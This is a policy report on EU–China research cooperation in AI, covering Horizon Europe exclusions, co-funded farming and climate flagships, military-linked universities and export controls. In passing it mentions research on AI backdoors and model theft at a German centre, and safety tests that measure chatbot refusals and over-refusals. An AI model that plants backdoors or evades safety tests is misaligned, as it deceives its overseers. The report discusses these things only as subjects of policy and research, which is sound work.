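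The 2027 call "International cooperation in AI" is the only Cluster 4 AI call with international cooperation in its title. It is not on the restricted list, so organisations from outside the EU can probably join on the usual terms, but Chinese organisations cannot because it is an Innovation Action.

A separate set of calls funds the development of trustworthy and responsible AI tools for science, according to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Key Changes in the Horizon Europe 2026–2027 Work Programme*. They include €26.5 million for about three projects on automated scientific discovery, with a deadline in February 2027. Chinese organisations are excluded because these calls are Research and Innovation Actions outside the open areas.

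By contrast, the Commission applies its general eligibility conditions to the doctoral networks in the same set, for which it has budgeted €30 million. These conditions do not bar Chinese organisations from training actions. A Beijing university not under the industry ministry could, for example, host a European doctoral student for a few months at its own expense. The student would be working on AI for science, and the host laboratory could be as good at AI as any that the Commission excludes from its research calls.

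### European Research Council and Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants

The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual scientists to pursue ideas of their own choosing. It has a separate work programme, and the General Annexes do not apply to its calls, so the general bar does not cover ERC grants. This makes little difference to Chinese universities, because the researcher must work at a host institution in the EU or an associated country. A Chinese computer scientist can apply, but only with such a host.

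Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions fund doctoral training, postdoctoral fellowships and staff exchanges. The General Annexes apply to these actions, and the Commission publishes the annexes on the scheme's website as the *MSCA Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025). But the fellowships and exchanges count as training and mobility, so the general bar does not cover them. A European postdoctoral researcher could still propose to spend part of a fellowship in an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University, which China's Ministry of Education oversees.

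The same researcher could no longer go to Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. Science|Business's *Despite risks, EU continues to fund research with Chinese military-linked universities* found four of the seven in five Marie Skłodowska-Curie projects, including one on heat in electronic devices and one on low-carbon cooling. The universities paid their own way but could take part in the research, meetings and staff exchanges. The new rule bars them from joining more such projects.

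### The Commission's reasons

The Commission gives two main reasons for the general bar: the deadlock over innovation in the roadmap talks, and Chinese policies that it says encourage the unwanted transfer of intellectual property to China. As examples of such policies, it lists the industrial strategy Made in China 2025, military-civil fusion, and China's laws on data, cybersecurity and national security.

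The stated reasons for excluding subsidiaries also include the risk of becoming dependent on China and losing Europe's technological lead. For the Seven Sons, they also include Horizon Europe's rule that projects must be exclusively civil. *Why Europe barred China from flagship Horizon research programmes* quotes Beatrice Plazzotta, a Commission analyst, who told a webinar that "we have to pay attention to what we do and who we collaborate with".

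The first reason for the exclusion fits Innovation Actions better than research. The Commission concludes from the roadmap talks that it should restrict "innovation-related activities", but it applies the restriction to nearly all Research and Innovation Actions outside the open areas. It does so even though it reports that the EU and China have made progress on the conditions for research.

The Commission could answer that research and innovation are hard to separate in AI, and several of its own calls support this. A Research and Innovation Action on AI data processing should reach technology readiness level 6 or 7, and another on generative AI should reach level 6. A Chinese partner in such a project would see technology that is nearly ready to use. The argument is much weaker for the frontier AI call, which stops at level 4.

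### The objections

Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, shares the Commission's concern but disagrees with the exclusion. According to TechRider's summary, she considers it exaggerated because intellectual property theft is more common between companies than between researchers. Her argument applies most to early research that the partners intend to publish anyway. It is less convincing for Horizon Europe consortia that include companies, since a Chinese university could gain access to a firm's unpublished code through the project.

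Article 40 would not fully solve this problem, because the Commission can use it to block a transfer of patents but not to take back knowledge that a partner has gained in meetings. A contract that limits each partner's access to code and data would address the problem more directly. The Commission could have required such contracts and allowed Chinese partners to stay, but checking them in every project would have taken more work than a general ban.

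Zhang also points out that China has become more closed. According to VnEconomy's *EU cấm tổ chức Trung Quốc xin tài trợ*, a Vietnamese article based on a South China Morning Post report, she says Beijing has tightened control over health and genetic data since 2021. This supports the Commission's complaint about reciprocity. She expects the EU's decision to strain relations further.

Cao Cong, a science policy expert at the University of Nottingham, said he was not surprised by the exclusion, partly because the EU had long criticised China's state-funded programmes for not being truly open to European researchers. He did not object to the decision. Reciprocity can explain why the EU withdrew some access, but not its choice of subjects, because a lack of access to Chinese programmes would give the Commission as much reason to close farming calls as AI calls.

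Chinese state media reject the security argument. *Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires* (Zhong and Hu, 2026), a commentary in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the argument contradictory because Horizon Europe funds only civilian work, which should not produce technology that threatens security. But the civilian-only rule covers only a project's aims, and others can still use the results for military purposes.

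They also argue that Europe loses from the exclusion. They write that China held 60 percent of the world's AI patents in 2025 and that papers co-written by Chinese and EU authors are now cited as often as those co-written by American and EU authors. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality because they treat a minor variation and a major invention alike. The citation comparison is better evidence that Europe benefits from these partnerships, though many probably never depended on Horizon Europe.

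In Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026), Zhang Mengting, a trade researcher at Ningbo University, argues that the EU's real weakness is turning research into products. She says excluding China would not solve that problem and could make it worse by cutting European laboratories off from Chinese manufacturing. She also warns that earlier exclusions pushed China to build its own satellite navigation system and space station. The Commission could reply that China was already seeking self-reliance in AI under Made in China 2025. It is hard to know whether the exclusion will speed this up.

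Wu Ji, who chairs China's society for space research, thinks the policy will do little harm to China and may isolate Europe. Denis Simon, of the Quincy Institute in Washington, sees the EU moving towards the American approach of guarding core technologies while trading in other areas. He thinks the EU may lose access to Chinese talent over time. The rules do not stop European universities from hiring Chinese researchers, so this loss would come from fewer joint projects and visits where researchers meet.

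Li Tang, a public policy researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Nature that cooperation between Europe and China continued at a similar level, partly because of the EU's commitment to open science. That commitment also limits what the exclusion can achieve. Horizon Europe projects must make their scientific papers freely available, so Chinese researchers can read them as soon as European researchers can. The exclusion mainly protects what the papers leave out, such as working code, failed experiments and practical skills.

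Shan Yuli, who studies sustainable development at the University of Birmingham, said the new rules had not affected his work with Chinese colleagues. His field is still open to Chinese organisations, however, so his experience is weak evidence of how the rules affect AI research.

### Chinese participation before and after

Chinese organisations had already been taking part less often before the 2026 exclusion. Over the seven years of Horizon 2020, they joined more than 280 grant agreements, or about 40 a year. In November 2025, nearly five years into Horizon Europe, CEIAS found about 107 projects in the Commission's project database with Chinese participants or partners, or roughly 22 a year.

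The comparison is rough because CEIAS may have counted only projects that were still running. The apparent fall also has several possible causes. The bar on Innovation Actions began in 2023, the pandemic had made travel to China difficult, and some universities were independently becoming more cautious. CEIAS mentions farming, energy storage and climate change as subjects of these projects but gives no figure for AI.

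It is too early to measure the effects of the 2026 rules. Horizon Europe normally allows eight months after a call's deadline for grants to be signed. The first AI in Science calls closed on 21 April 2026, so their grants would be due around December. New Chinese participations in Cluster 4 AI projects should be close to zero, apart from any exceptions. The 107 existing projects can mostly continue, since the new eligibility rules apply to calls under the new work programme.

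VnEconomy reports that Chinese media expected the exclusion to have only a limited effect, because cooperation in some key fields had already fallen to a record low. If they are right, the exclusion mostly confirmed an existing decline. The harm would then come mainly from projects that researchers never propose, which no database records.

### What may change in 2028

Horizon Europe's rules expire at the end of 2027. The next programme, also called Horizon Europe, will run from 2028 to 2034, and the Commission has proposed a budget of €175 billion. Two laws will govern it. Parliament and the Council together adopt the main regulation, which includes the rules on who may take part. The Council alone adopts the specific programme, after consulting Parliament.

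The Council settled its negotiating position on the specific programme in June 2026, except for the budget. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) would require work programmes to identify the "actions to which specific rules apply, in particular on research security". The article on work programmes names no country. The Council also wants research partnerships between the EU, governments and industry to stay open to international members where appropriate, "with due regard to economic and research security".

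The Council's text would therefore keep the current process for the most important decisions, in which the Commission writes the restrictions into each work programme and a committee of national officials votes on the programme. The Commission could extend the exclusion of Chinese organisations into 2028 without new legislation, or drop it for a particular AI safety call. The European Research Council would keep its own work programme, over which national governments would have less influence.

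The Commission has also proposed that the next programme "may support dual-use actions", while the current one funds only civil projects. If Parliament and the Council agree, Chinese critics will no longer be able to argue that Horizon Europe is purely civilian. The Commission would have a stronger reason to exclude Chinese organisations, since some projects would have openly military uses.

Parliament's debate has focused on countries other than China. Its draft rules would require non-EU countries to respect European values, including human rights, international law and the UN convention against genocide, in order to participate, according to Ynetnews' *'BDS's biggest victory ever'*. Israeli officials believe the condition was written with Israel in mind. Parliament was due to vote by the end of November 2026, and would then have to reach agreement with the Council.

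In June 2026 the Russell Group and German U15, which represent leading British and German research universities, asked the EU to open Horizon Europe to all "trusted partners", according to Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could 'weaken collaboration with UK'* (2026). China is unlikely to count as one, given the Commission's current list of concerns about it.

A values condition could still affect China more than intended. The Commission now justifies its restrictions on grounds of technology, intellectual property and the military, so it has left farming and climate research open. A condition on human rights would apply to every subject. If the final text covers unfunded partners as well as funded ones, Chinese organisations could lose access to the calls still open to them.

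## The jointly funded programmes on farming and climate

Chinese organisations can still join EU research on many subjects, but the Commission and the Chinese government have a standing arrangement to co-fund projects only in farming, climate and biodiversity. The arrangement dates from 2015, when it covered many more fields. It is the closest existing model for a joint programme on AI safety.

### How co-funding began

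The EU used to pay Chinese researchers directly. Under the programme that ran from 2007 to 2013, Chinese organisations took part in projects 651 times and received €53.5 million from the EU, according to the European Commission's *Roadmap for EU-China S&T cooperation* (2018). The next programme, Horizon 2020, ended automatic funding for China and other large emerging economies. By October 2018, almost five years into that programme, Chinese organisations had taken part 337 times and received only €3.1 million.

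The Chinese government set up the co-funding mechanism to fill this gap. In December 2015 MOST opened a first call worth 200 million yuan (€28 million) for Chinese partner organisations in Horizon 2020 proposals, according to Kooperation international's *Update on the EU-China Research and Innovation Co-Funding Mechanism*. The ministry later committed the same sum for each year up to 2020. China Daily (2015) reported that the Commission expected to spend over €100 million a year on the European members of projects with Chinese participants.

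By the end of Horizon 2020, Chinese participations had passed 600, close to the previous programme's total, although China now paid most of its own costs. The mechanism probably helped, but the Commission had also started writing calls specifically for cooperation with China.

The two sides concentrated on five themes, which they called flagships. MOST supported food, agriculture and biotechnology; environment and sustainable cities; and surface transport. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology paid for aviation, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China funded biotechnology for the environment and health.

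The money came from two budgets, so both funders had to choose the same projects. *Biotechnology for Environment and Human Health*, a booklet by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the Commission and the Foundation ran into difficulties with their joint panels in 2018. The Foundation paid for only one of the two winning projects, and the Chinese members of the other had to find money elsewhere. The two funders then went back to evaluating proposals separately and comparing the results. In 2020 they hoped to fund two projects, but only one proposal passed both evaluations.

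### Digital projects under Horizon 2020

None of the five flagships covered digital technology. Information and communication technology was on the wider list of fields open to co-funding, according to SESEC, a European project on standardisation in China. The Commission nevertheless recorded a fall in Chinese participation in digital projects after it changed the funding rules.

For fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, the EU and China used a looser method called twinning, in which neither side had to join the other's grant. The EU funded 5G-Drive, a project that started in September 2018, and its members worked closely with a separate programme that China funded.

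Some EU money for digital research still reached Chinese companies through their European subsidiaries. The European Commission reported that by October 2018, European branches of the telecoms company Huawei were partners in 19 projects and had received €11.5 million. The ownership conditions in some of today's calls would exclude such subsidiaries.

### The two remaining flagships

Horizon Europe kept the farming flagship and added one on climate change and biodiversity. In April 2023, during the programme's third year, the Commission announced an arrangement to support both until 2024, amid a debate in Europe about alleged Chinese interference in research, according to Research Professional News.

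By July 2026 the two sides had renewed the arrangement for 2025–2027, although the Chinese state-linked outlet Dang cited did not give the signing date. MOST is now the only Chinese funder the EU Delegation to China lists for the mechanism.

The farming flagship's name has also changed from "Food, Agriculture and Biotechnology" to "Food, Agriculture and Biosolutions". This may only reflect fashion, but The Next Web's *The EU’s strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) lists biotechnology beside AI among the critical fields that the EU has restricted. The separate biotechnology flagship from Horizon 2020 has no successor.

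### From a call to a grant

A flagship project begins with an ordinary Horizon Europe call. A 2022 call in the circular economy and bioeconomy part of Cluster 6 "strongly encouraged" cooperation with China, according to its CORDIS description. The Commission planned to coordinate the call with MOST, but would run it as a normal call if MOST did not agree to fund the Chinese partners.

European and Chinese researchers send a joint proposal to the Commission. The proposal lists the Chinese organisations as associated partners, so they get no EU money if it wins, but it includes their share of the budget.

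The Chinese members then need a second approval, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The ministry's *“政府间国际科技创新合作”重点专项2025年度第一批项目申报指南*, its guide to a call in late 2024, sets out the conditions. The Chinese organisations in a project must agree on one of them to submit a single application. They must attach the full English proposal, with a Chinese translation of the budget and of their own part of the research. They cannot ask MOST for more than the European proposal budgeted for them, and the project should not last more than four years.

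The EU and Chinese funding timetables match poorly. The late-2024 call from China's Ministry of Science and Technology covered projects from Horizon Europe's 2022, 2023 and 2024 calls, so a consortium that had applied in 2022 might already have been working for a year or more. The Chinese members had to fund their own work until then or start late. The ministry's next list of calls, in *“政府间国际科技创新合作”重点专项2026年度第一批项目申报指南* (2025), had no item for the EU, although the ministry may have planned one for later.

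The sums are also much smaller than before. MOST expected to support about ten projects with around 30 million yuan in total, or roughly €400,000 each. Under Horizon 2020 it had committed 200 million yuan a year, though that covered more fields. The 2026 list includes 140 million yuan for about 70 projects with the United States, and AI is not among their fields either.

NEXRUR, a project on new business models for farmers and rural areas, is an example of the double structure. Its Chinese members held their own kickoff meeting in Xiamen in October 2025, according to China Daily's *China-EU agricultural flagship project is launched in Xiamen* (2025). It aims to raise farm productivity and farmers' incomes and to revive rural areas, partly by comparing China's rural policy with the EU's Green Deal. The date fits a grant from the late-2024 call, but the article does not name the funder.

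Both funders limit technology development to technology readiness level (TRL) 4. A 2026 call on farmland biodiversity, reposted by EU Funding Assistance, encourages cooperation with China and rules out developing "specific technologies above TRL 4". A team could therefore build a soil sensor and test it in a laboratory, but not develop it further through trials on working farms. Because the limit applies to developing technology, it probably does not stop NEXRUR's researchers from studying how real farms earn money.

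### AI inside farming and climate research

The MOST conditions for EU projects specify the field and the readiness level but do not mention AI methods. A project that trains software to recognise crop disease in photographs would therefore count as farming research. In the same guide, MOST lists AI as a separate field for joint projects with Malaysia, Myanmar and Russia.

It is hard to tell how many flagship projects use AI, because neither funder sorts them by AI use. MOST's other calls suggest that AI is now a normal tool in these subjects. For projects with the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental body in which the EU and China both take part, MOST wants a system that uses AI and satellite data to track locusts and pine wilt disease, with at least 85 percent accuracy in the worst-affected areas.

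Elsewhere, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) treats very similar work as AI research. *“战略性科技创新合作”重点专项2026年度联合研发与示范项目申报指南*, its 2026 guide for "strategic" cooperation with foreign partners, includes a project on recognising pests from their sounds, images and behaviour, listed under AI next to projects on AI chips and robots.

Sorting projects by field therefore allows joint work on image recognition, which has military uses, under the farming flagship, but excludes a study of how often chatbots make mistakes. The readiness limit reduces the risk from the farming projects, and much of the image recognition they need is already public. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for treating AI safety research as more sensitive simply because it belongs to Cluster 4.

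### Why climate qualified and AI did not

Climate research started with a political basis that AI lacks, because the EU and China have no AI treaty comparable to the Paris Agreement. At their Beijing summit in July 2025, EU and Chinese leaders called the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement "the cornerstone of international climate cooperation", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU-China*. In June 2026, officials from both sides also recognised the role of the UN's scientific panels on climate and biodiversity (European Commission, 2026). Researchers who disagree about a result can therefore refer to targets and assessments that both sides accept.

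The Commission and the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences signed a letter of intent in 2013, and by October 2018 they had 13 joint projects with 63 Chinese partner organisations. One project on food safety had 15 participants from the EU and 18 from China. When the Commission became more selective, it could keep a farming programme that already worked, whereas a programme on AI would have been new.

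The two fields also differ in who benefits from success. If Chinese farmers cut their methane emissions with a method developed in Europe, Europe benefits too. Jian Junbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that the flagships' subjects could help both economies and the global climate agenda. If a joint project gives a Chinese laboratory a more capable AI model, the EU may see a stronger competitor or a military risk.

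AI safety research can have both shared benefits and military uses. Europe benefits if a Chinese chatbot refuses to help make a pathogen, because an outbreak could cross borders. But a method that makes AI more reliable can also make a weapon more reliable, and the Commission cannot easily separate civilian from military uses when it writes a call for proposals. The argument for the climate flagship therefore applies better to safety research on misuse and accidents than to research on reliability in general.

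### What an AI safety flagship would need

The EU and China would first have to agree on a theme. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) already accepts AI as a subject for cooperation with individual European countries. A draft of its second list for 2026, *“政府间国际科技创新合作”重点专项2026年度第二批联合研发项目申报指南*, names AI as a field for joint laboratories with eleven of them, including France, Italy and the Netherlands. But most of the ten AI projects in MOST's strategic programme are about building or using AI. In one, MOST asks for European partners to help train models on chips from companies other than Nvidia, which is the kind of work the EU wants to avoid.

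The Commission would then have to admit Chinese organisations to a call in a closed cluster. It could do so in the text of the call, which would be more predictable for applicants than a case-by-case exception. The Commission has included Chinese participation in call conditions before. For two Horizon 2020 calls on nature in cities, it required at least three Chinese partners in every project.

Twinning would be a more modest alternative. A European project and a Chinese one could run the same safety tests on different models and compare the results. Because the Chinese team would not be a member of the EU project, the Commission might not need an exception. Each team would still have to decide what it could share.

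Finding a Chinese funder seems to be the easiest condition to meet. MOST's strategic programme for 2026 offers 7.5 million yuan for research with foreign partners on the safety of AI-controlled robots, if the Chinese side at least matches that sum. The 7.5 million yuan is two and a half times the average for a flagship project. The researchers must test at least 1,000 situations in which a robot physically interacts with its surroundings. The system should block at least 99 percent of harmful actions and refuse at least 95 percent of dangerous instructions, while wrongly refusing no more than 3 percent of normal tasks.

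MOST also wants the two sides to build an open benchmark, test each other's work, write at least five joint papers and study how to share attack examples legally across borders. This is close to what a safety flagship would need. However, the topic is one of 78 in the programme, and robot safety is only a small part of AI safety. MOST's interest in it does not mean the ministry would fund tests of whether Chinese chatbots can help with cyberattacks.

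The fourth condition is that the partners can publish their results. The biotechnology flagship produced 90 peer-reviewed papers and one patent, but the EU's requirement to publish openly applied only to the European members, because the Chinese members had not signed the grant agreement. MOST also expects at least half of the joint papers from its 2026 projects to appear in Chinese journals. An AI safety flagship would need one publication rule for all partners, agreed before the work begins.

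The application procedure would need to change as well. Sending MOST the full proposal does little harm in soil research, but a proposal for AI safety research might describe weaknesses in a European company's model that the company has not yet fixed. Leaving these details out would make it harder for the evaluators in Brussels to judge the work. MOST could instead accept a summary of the proposal and the full text of only the Chinese members' tasks.

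Waiting up to two years for Chinese funding would also be a bigger problem for AI than for farming, since the models a team planned to test could be out of date before its Chinese members were paid. The Commission has already adopted its 2026–2027 work programme and would have to amend it to add a joint call. The EU and China could more realistically agree on an AI safety theme during 2027, when they will have to decide whether to continue the two existing flagships under the programme that starts in 2028.

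## Military-linked universities and export controls on AI research

Any joint work on AI, including safety work, raises the concern behind the Horizon Europe exclusion, which is that knowledge shared with a Chinese university may reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Under the funding rules, eligibility depends on who the partner is. Export controls apply regardless of who funds the research, and they depend mostly on what the partners send each other.

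### Military-civil fusion and the Seven Sons

Military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies, aims to strengthen both China's economy and its armed forces. President Hu Jintao promoted the policy in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, according to Joske's *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Under a 2018 policy document, China's leading universities were to join the system and transfer technology in both directions between military and civilian use.

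Accounts differ on how far the policy reaches into ordinary laboratories. *Professor der Bundeswehr-Uni forscht mit militärnahen Einrichtungen in China* (Eckert, 2026), an article for the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV, describes a state doctrine under which the military should get any civilian research on request. Joske, more cautiously, finds that the policy is breaking down barriers in many universities but has not removed them. His evidence is mostly about money, laboratories and scholarships that draw civilian scientists into defence work, and it does not show that the military routinely collects the results of every civilian project.

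The Seven Sons of National Defence are the clearest examples of nominally civilian universities with military ties. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University.

*The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024), a Harvard paper, explains why these seven Chinese universities answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology rather than the Ministry of Education. After 1949, China copied the Soviet system, in which ministries ran their own specialist universities. A 1999 reform ended most of these arrangements but left the Seven Sons under a ministry. The industry ministry funds them, helps choose their presidents and party secretaries, and sends officials to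 guide their meetings.

The universities' budgets and graduates' jobs are better evidence of military work than supervision by the ministry, which also regulates civilian telecoms and software. Joske found that more than 10,000 of their graduates join the defence research sector each year, just under 30 percent of those who find jobs. About half of the universities' research spending goes to defence. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 1.97 billion yuan on it in 2018, or 52 percent of its research budget, and Beihang spent roughly 60 percent.

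The seven universities' published work looks more ordinary. Murphy sorted their English-language science papers from 2013 to 2022 by journal category. Electrical and electronic engineering was the largest category at six of them, and materials science was the largest at Northwestern Polytechnical University. All seven also published widely in computer science. But classified work does not appear in journals, and Murphy's data exclude papers in Chinese, so the published record probably understates the military share of their research.

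The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs to the PLA and reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Joske told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) for *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022) that NUDT's research ranges from hypersonic and nuclear weapons to quantum supercomputers. A German professor whose former doctoral student now works there told DW that staff are not allowed to talk about their work.

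The Commission's strictest funding rule bars the Seven Sons from every part of Horizon Europe. Its wording covers universities under China's industry ministry, so it does not seem to apply to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is subject only to the general bar on Chinese organisations. A consortium could in theory propose NUDT as an unfunded partner in a climate project, but the requirement that projects be exclusively civil would probably prevent this.

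### How ASPI rates Chinese institutions

Many universities and governments use ASPI's database to check Chinese partners. For the first version, Joske and his colleagues searched the Chinese-language websites of universities and government agencies in 2019. They recorded defence laboratories, clearances for classified weapons work, agreements with the state defence industry agency, and known cases of espionage or illegal exports. They then rated each institution's risk as very high, high, medium or low.

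ASPI's 2019 database placed 92 institutions in its top risk category: 52 belonging to the PLA, eight security or intelligence institutions, 12 defence companies and 20 civilian universities. Another 67 civilian universities received lower ratings. ASPI chose institutions with known military or security links, or a record of espionage or human rights abuses, so the database cannot show what share of all Chinese universities is risky.

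ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, which now has 186 entries, rates whole institutions. It gives Peking University a "high" rating, one step below Harbin Institute of Technology. That rating covers both a linguist who studies how chatbots handle dialects and a colleague in a defence laboratory. It is a good reason to find out more about a partner's department, but it provides little information about a particular project.

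In 2025 ASPI raised some of the database's ratings and added entries, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ten of its institutes. According to *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article in ASPI's own magazine, The Strategist, leading Chinese universities had greatly increased their research with Russian institutions since 2019, and dozens had moved closer to state-owned arms manufacturers. The University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025) warned its researchers that the updated version requires a paid subscription. A small university without a subscription would have to rely on older or less detailed information.

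### Counting joint papers with the military

In May 2022 a group of European newsrooms, led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and CORRECTIV, published the China Science Investigation. The journalists searched about 350,000 scientific publications for papers that researchers at European universities had co-written with researchers at Chinese military institutions. They found 2,994 such papers since 2000, according to NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades* (2022).

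NUDT accounted for 2,210 of the papers, or about three quarters. British universities contributed to 1,389, German ones to 349 and Dutch ones to 288. DW gives a lower German figure, at least 230, probably because it counts only papers with NUDT. Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, reports that another partner was the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear, conventional and laser weapons.

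The joint papers covered subjects including drones, AI, radar, quantum research and underwater communication. Their number rose from under 150 in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2019 and then fell, Science|Business reported. DW notes that several papers may come from the same project.

The total is a count of co-authored papers, most of which experts did not review for military uses. DW and its German partners asked independent researchers about a selection of the German papers, and the researchers confirmed possible dual-use applications "to varying degrees".

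The military papers are also a small part of joint research. They peaked at nearly 400 a year across all subjects, while MERICS counted an average of about 6,000 joint papers a year on AI alone. However, MERICS's *AI entanglements* concluded that many of those AI papers had military or surveillance uses. If so, most of the sensitive work involved universities outside the PLA, and refusing to work with NUDT would not affect it.

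Newer counts cover single institutions or countries outside Europe. In June 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt examined 123 papers that researchers at CISPA, a German centre for cybersecurity and AI, wrote with Chinese scholars between 2020 and 2025. UDN's *德媒揭大陸軍工背景學者參與德資安研究 引國安疑慮*, a Taiwanese summary, lists face recognition, the theft of AI models, and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave) among the subjects. Several of the centre's Chinese researchers came from the Seven Sons.

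Much of this is also technical AI safety research, since removing a backdoor requires knowing how attackers build one. Handelsblatt's report led the German government to order an audit by the accounting firm KPMG. The auditors found that the centre's management had not adequately met its duties on export control, secrecy and research security, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer*. The Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026) reported that sensitive findings could have leaked at any time, but that the centre's records were too poor to show whether any had. The audit therefore did not prove any transfer to China.

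Strider (2026) counted more than 6,000 Australian papers with PLA-affiliated organisations since 2020, including more than 300 with a Seven Sons university. Datenna (2026) cites a report that found about 1,400 projects with Chinese links in research funded by the US defence department. Roughly 700 of them involved universities with direct ties to the PLA. Both companies sell tools for finding such links, so they benefit from alarming totals, and a broad definition of "affiliated" raises the total. Even so, the American figures suggest that a defence ministry's own funding rules do not reliably keep military-linked partners out.

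### A paper on following people in video

One paper that DW examined, on tracking groups of people, had a co-author at NUDT who had already won many military awards. DW did not name the paper or its authors, to protect them from retaliation. The general technique is well known and has both civilian and military uses.

Tracking software usually works in three steps. First, a neural network draws a box around each person in every frame of a video, having been trained on images with boxes drawn by hand. Second, the software uses each box's speed and direction to predict where it will be in the next frame. Third, it matches the predictions to the new boxes by position and appearance, such as coat colour, so that each person keeps the same number throughout the video. To follow groups, the software also works out which people keep moving together.

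A railway company could use the result to notice when a platform is becoming dangerously crowded, and police could use it to find out who met whom at a protest. A researcher DW consulted said that one would have to "make a real effort not to see the dual-use applications". The researcher could not rule out its use against Uyghurs, the Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers.

To follow vehicles from a drone, an air force would have to retrain the first step on aerial images and correct for camera movement. The prediction and matching steps would need much less work, and tracking papers often contribute a better matching method.

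Any army can read the published paper, so the NUDT researcher's advantage would have been working code, tuned settings and months of practice with a European team. This makes the military benefit of co-authorship hard to measure, and that benefit may be small when the code is public.

DW's experts also looked at a paper on estimating the distance of objects in an image. One of them said an adversary could use the technique to get more information from poor-quality pictures, while open-source investigators could use it to confirm the secret sites of repressive governments. He thought the balance of risks and benefits was unclear.

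Safety research on systems that track people can also have both civilian and military uses. Measuring how often a tracker confuses two people in dark coats helps a railway company avoid false alarms, and would also help an army avoid following the wrong target.

### What the Dual-Use Regulation covers

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, has applied since September 2021 and requires a licence to export items on the EU's common list. CEIAS notes that the regulation also applies to academic research, along with a 2021 Commission recommendation on how universities should comply.

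Under the regulation, a researcher in Leuven exports controlled software if she emails it to a colleague in Beijing or puts it on a server that he can open there. Reading controlled technical details to him over the telephone is also an export. If he visits Leuven, teaching him how to use a listed item can count as "technical assistance". She needs a licence for that if the export authority has told her that the item may serve one of the weapons or military purposes named in the regulation. If she already knows of such a purpose, she must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

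Two exemptions in the list's notes matter for universities. Controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain, meaning information available without restrictions on sharing it. They also do not apply to basic scientific research, which the list defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a practical aim.

Once a paper is openly published, most of the legal problem with sharing the information in it goes away. Unpublished code, drafts and laboratory notes are not exempt just because the researchers plan to release them. Exchanges during a project can therefore need a licence even if the final article does not.

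The exemption for basic research is harder to apply in AI, where a new method often has an obvious use. The jointly funded EU–China programmes are limited to technology readiness level 4 or below. Most work at level 4 has a practical aim, so a project can stay within the limit without legally qualifying as basic research.

In Germany, researchers must first decide for themselves whether their work has a dual-use application. If it does, they need a licence from the federal export office for joint publications with scientists outside the EU or for guest lectures abroad, according to DW. One university told DW that it had seen no reason to apply for a licence for a paper because it was basic research. An export control officer described the practice for basic research as "anything goes". Institutions that benefit from the basic research exemption can interpret it much more broadly than its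 text.

American law can apply on top of EU law. The Seven Sons are all on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, Murphy notes, and the list's licence requirements also cover re-exports. A Dutch laboratory that wanted to send controlled American equipment or software to Beihang would need permission from both the US and Dutch governments.

### Whether AI is on the control list

EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary, gives ten categories of listed items, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors, and aerospace. AI is not one of them. The list covers some computer chips, including certain chips designed for neural networks, but has no general entry for AI software or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

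The United States introduced an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would withdraw the rule. The EU never adopted an equivalent. A European laboratory can therefore usually send an ordinary chatbot's weights to Shanghai without an export licence, although its contract with the developer may forbid it.

Some AI work still falls under control-list entries that do not mention AI. The list covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which secretly gets past a computer's defences. An AI agent built to break into networks could meet that description, even if its developers only want to measure the danger. The list also covers technology needed to produce certain pathogens.

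Whether test results need a licence depends on what they contain. If a team reports that a model refused 97 percent of dangerous requests, that figure contains nothing on the export control list. But the full record of the other 3 percent may include working cyberattack code or detailed instructions for growing a listed pathogen, and sending it to China could need a licence. Teams could reduce the problem by sharing scores but not the dangerous answers.

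EU export controls have a separate clause on cybersurveillance technology, which can require a licence for unlisted items if they may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A university would have to consider this clause before sharing face-recognition software with a Chinese police institute. It would not usually matter for a joint study of how often chatbots invent facts.

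### Military use and the 1989 arms embargo

An unlisted item can also need a licence because of its intended use. According to EUR-Lex, these uses include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. Military use covers both items that will go into weapons and equipment for developing or producing weapons. A licence is required if an export authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be meant for one of these uses. Exporters who already know this must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

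EU leaders imposed an arms embargo on China in June 1989, after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and it is still in place. But EU Monitor's text of the regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a Council decision or common position, or by certain international bodies. The 1989 embargo is a declaration by the European Council, the summit of national leaders, and predates the EU's common foreign policy.

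On a plain reading, the China embargo does not trigger the military-use clause. An exporter could send an unlisted vehicle-tracking program to the National University of Defense Technology without a licence, even knowing that the People's Liberation Army would use it. National authorities interpret the embargo themselves, so some might disagree. They can also add items to their own control lists on grounds of public security.

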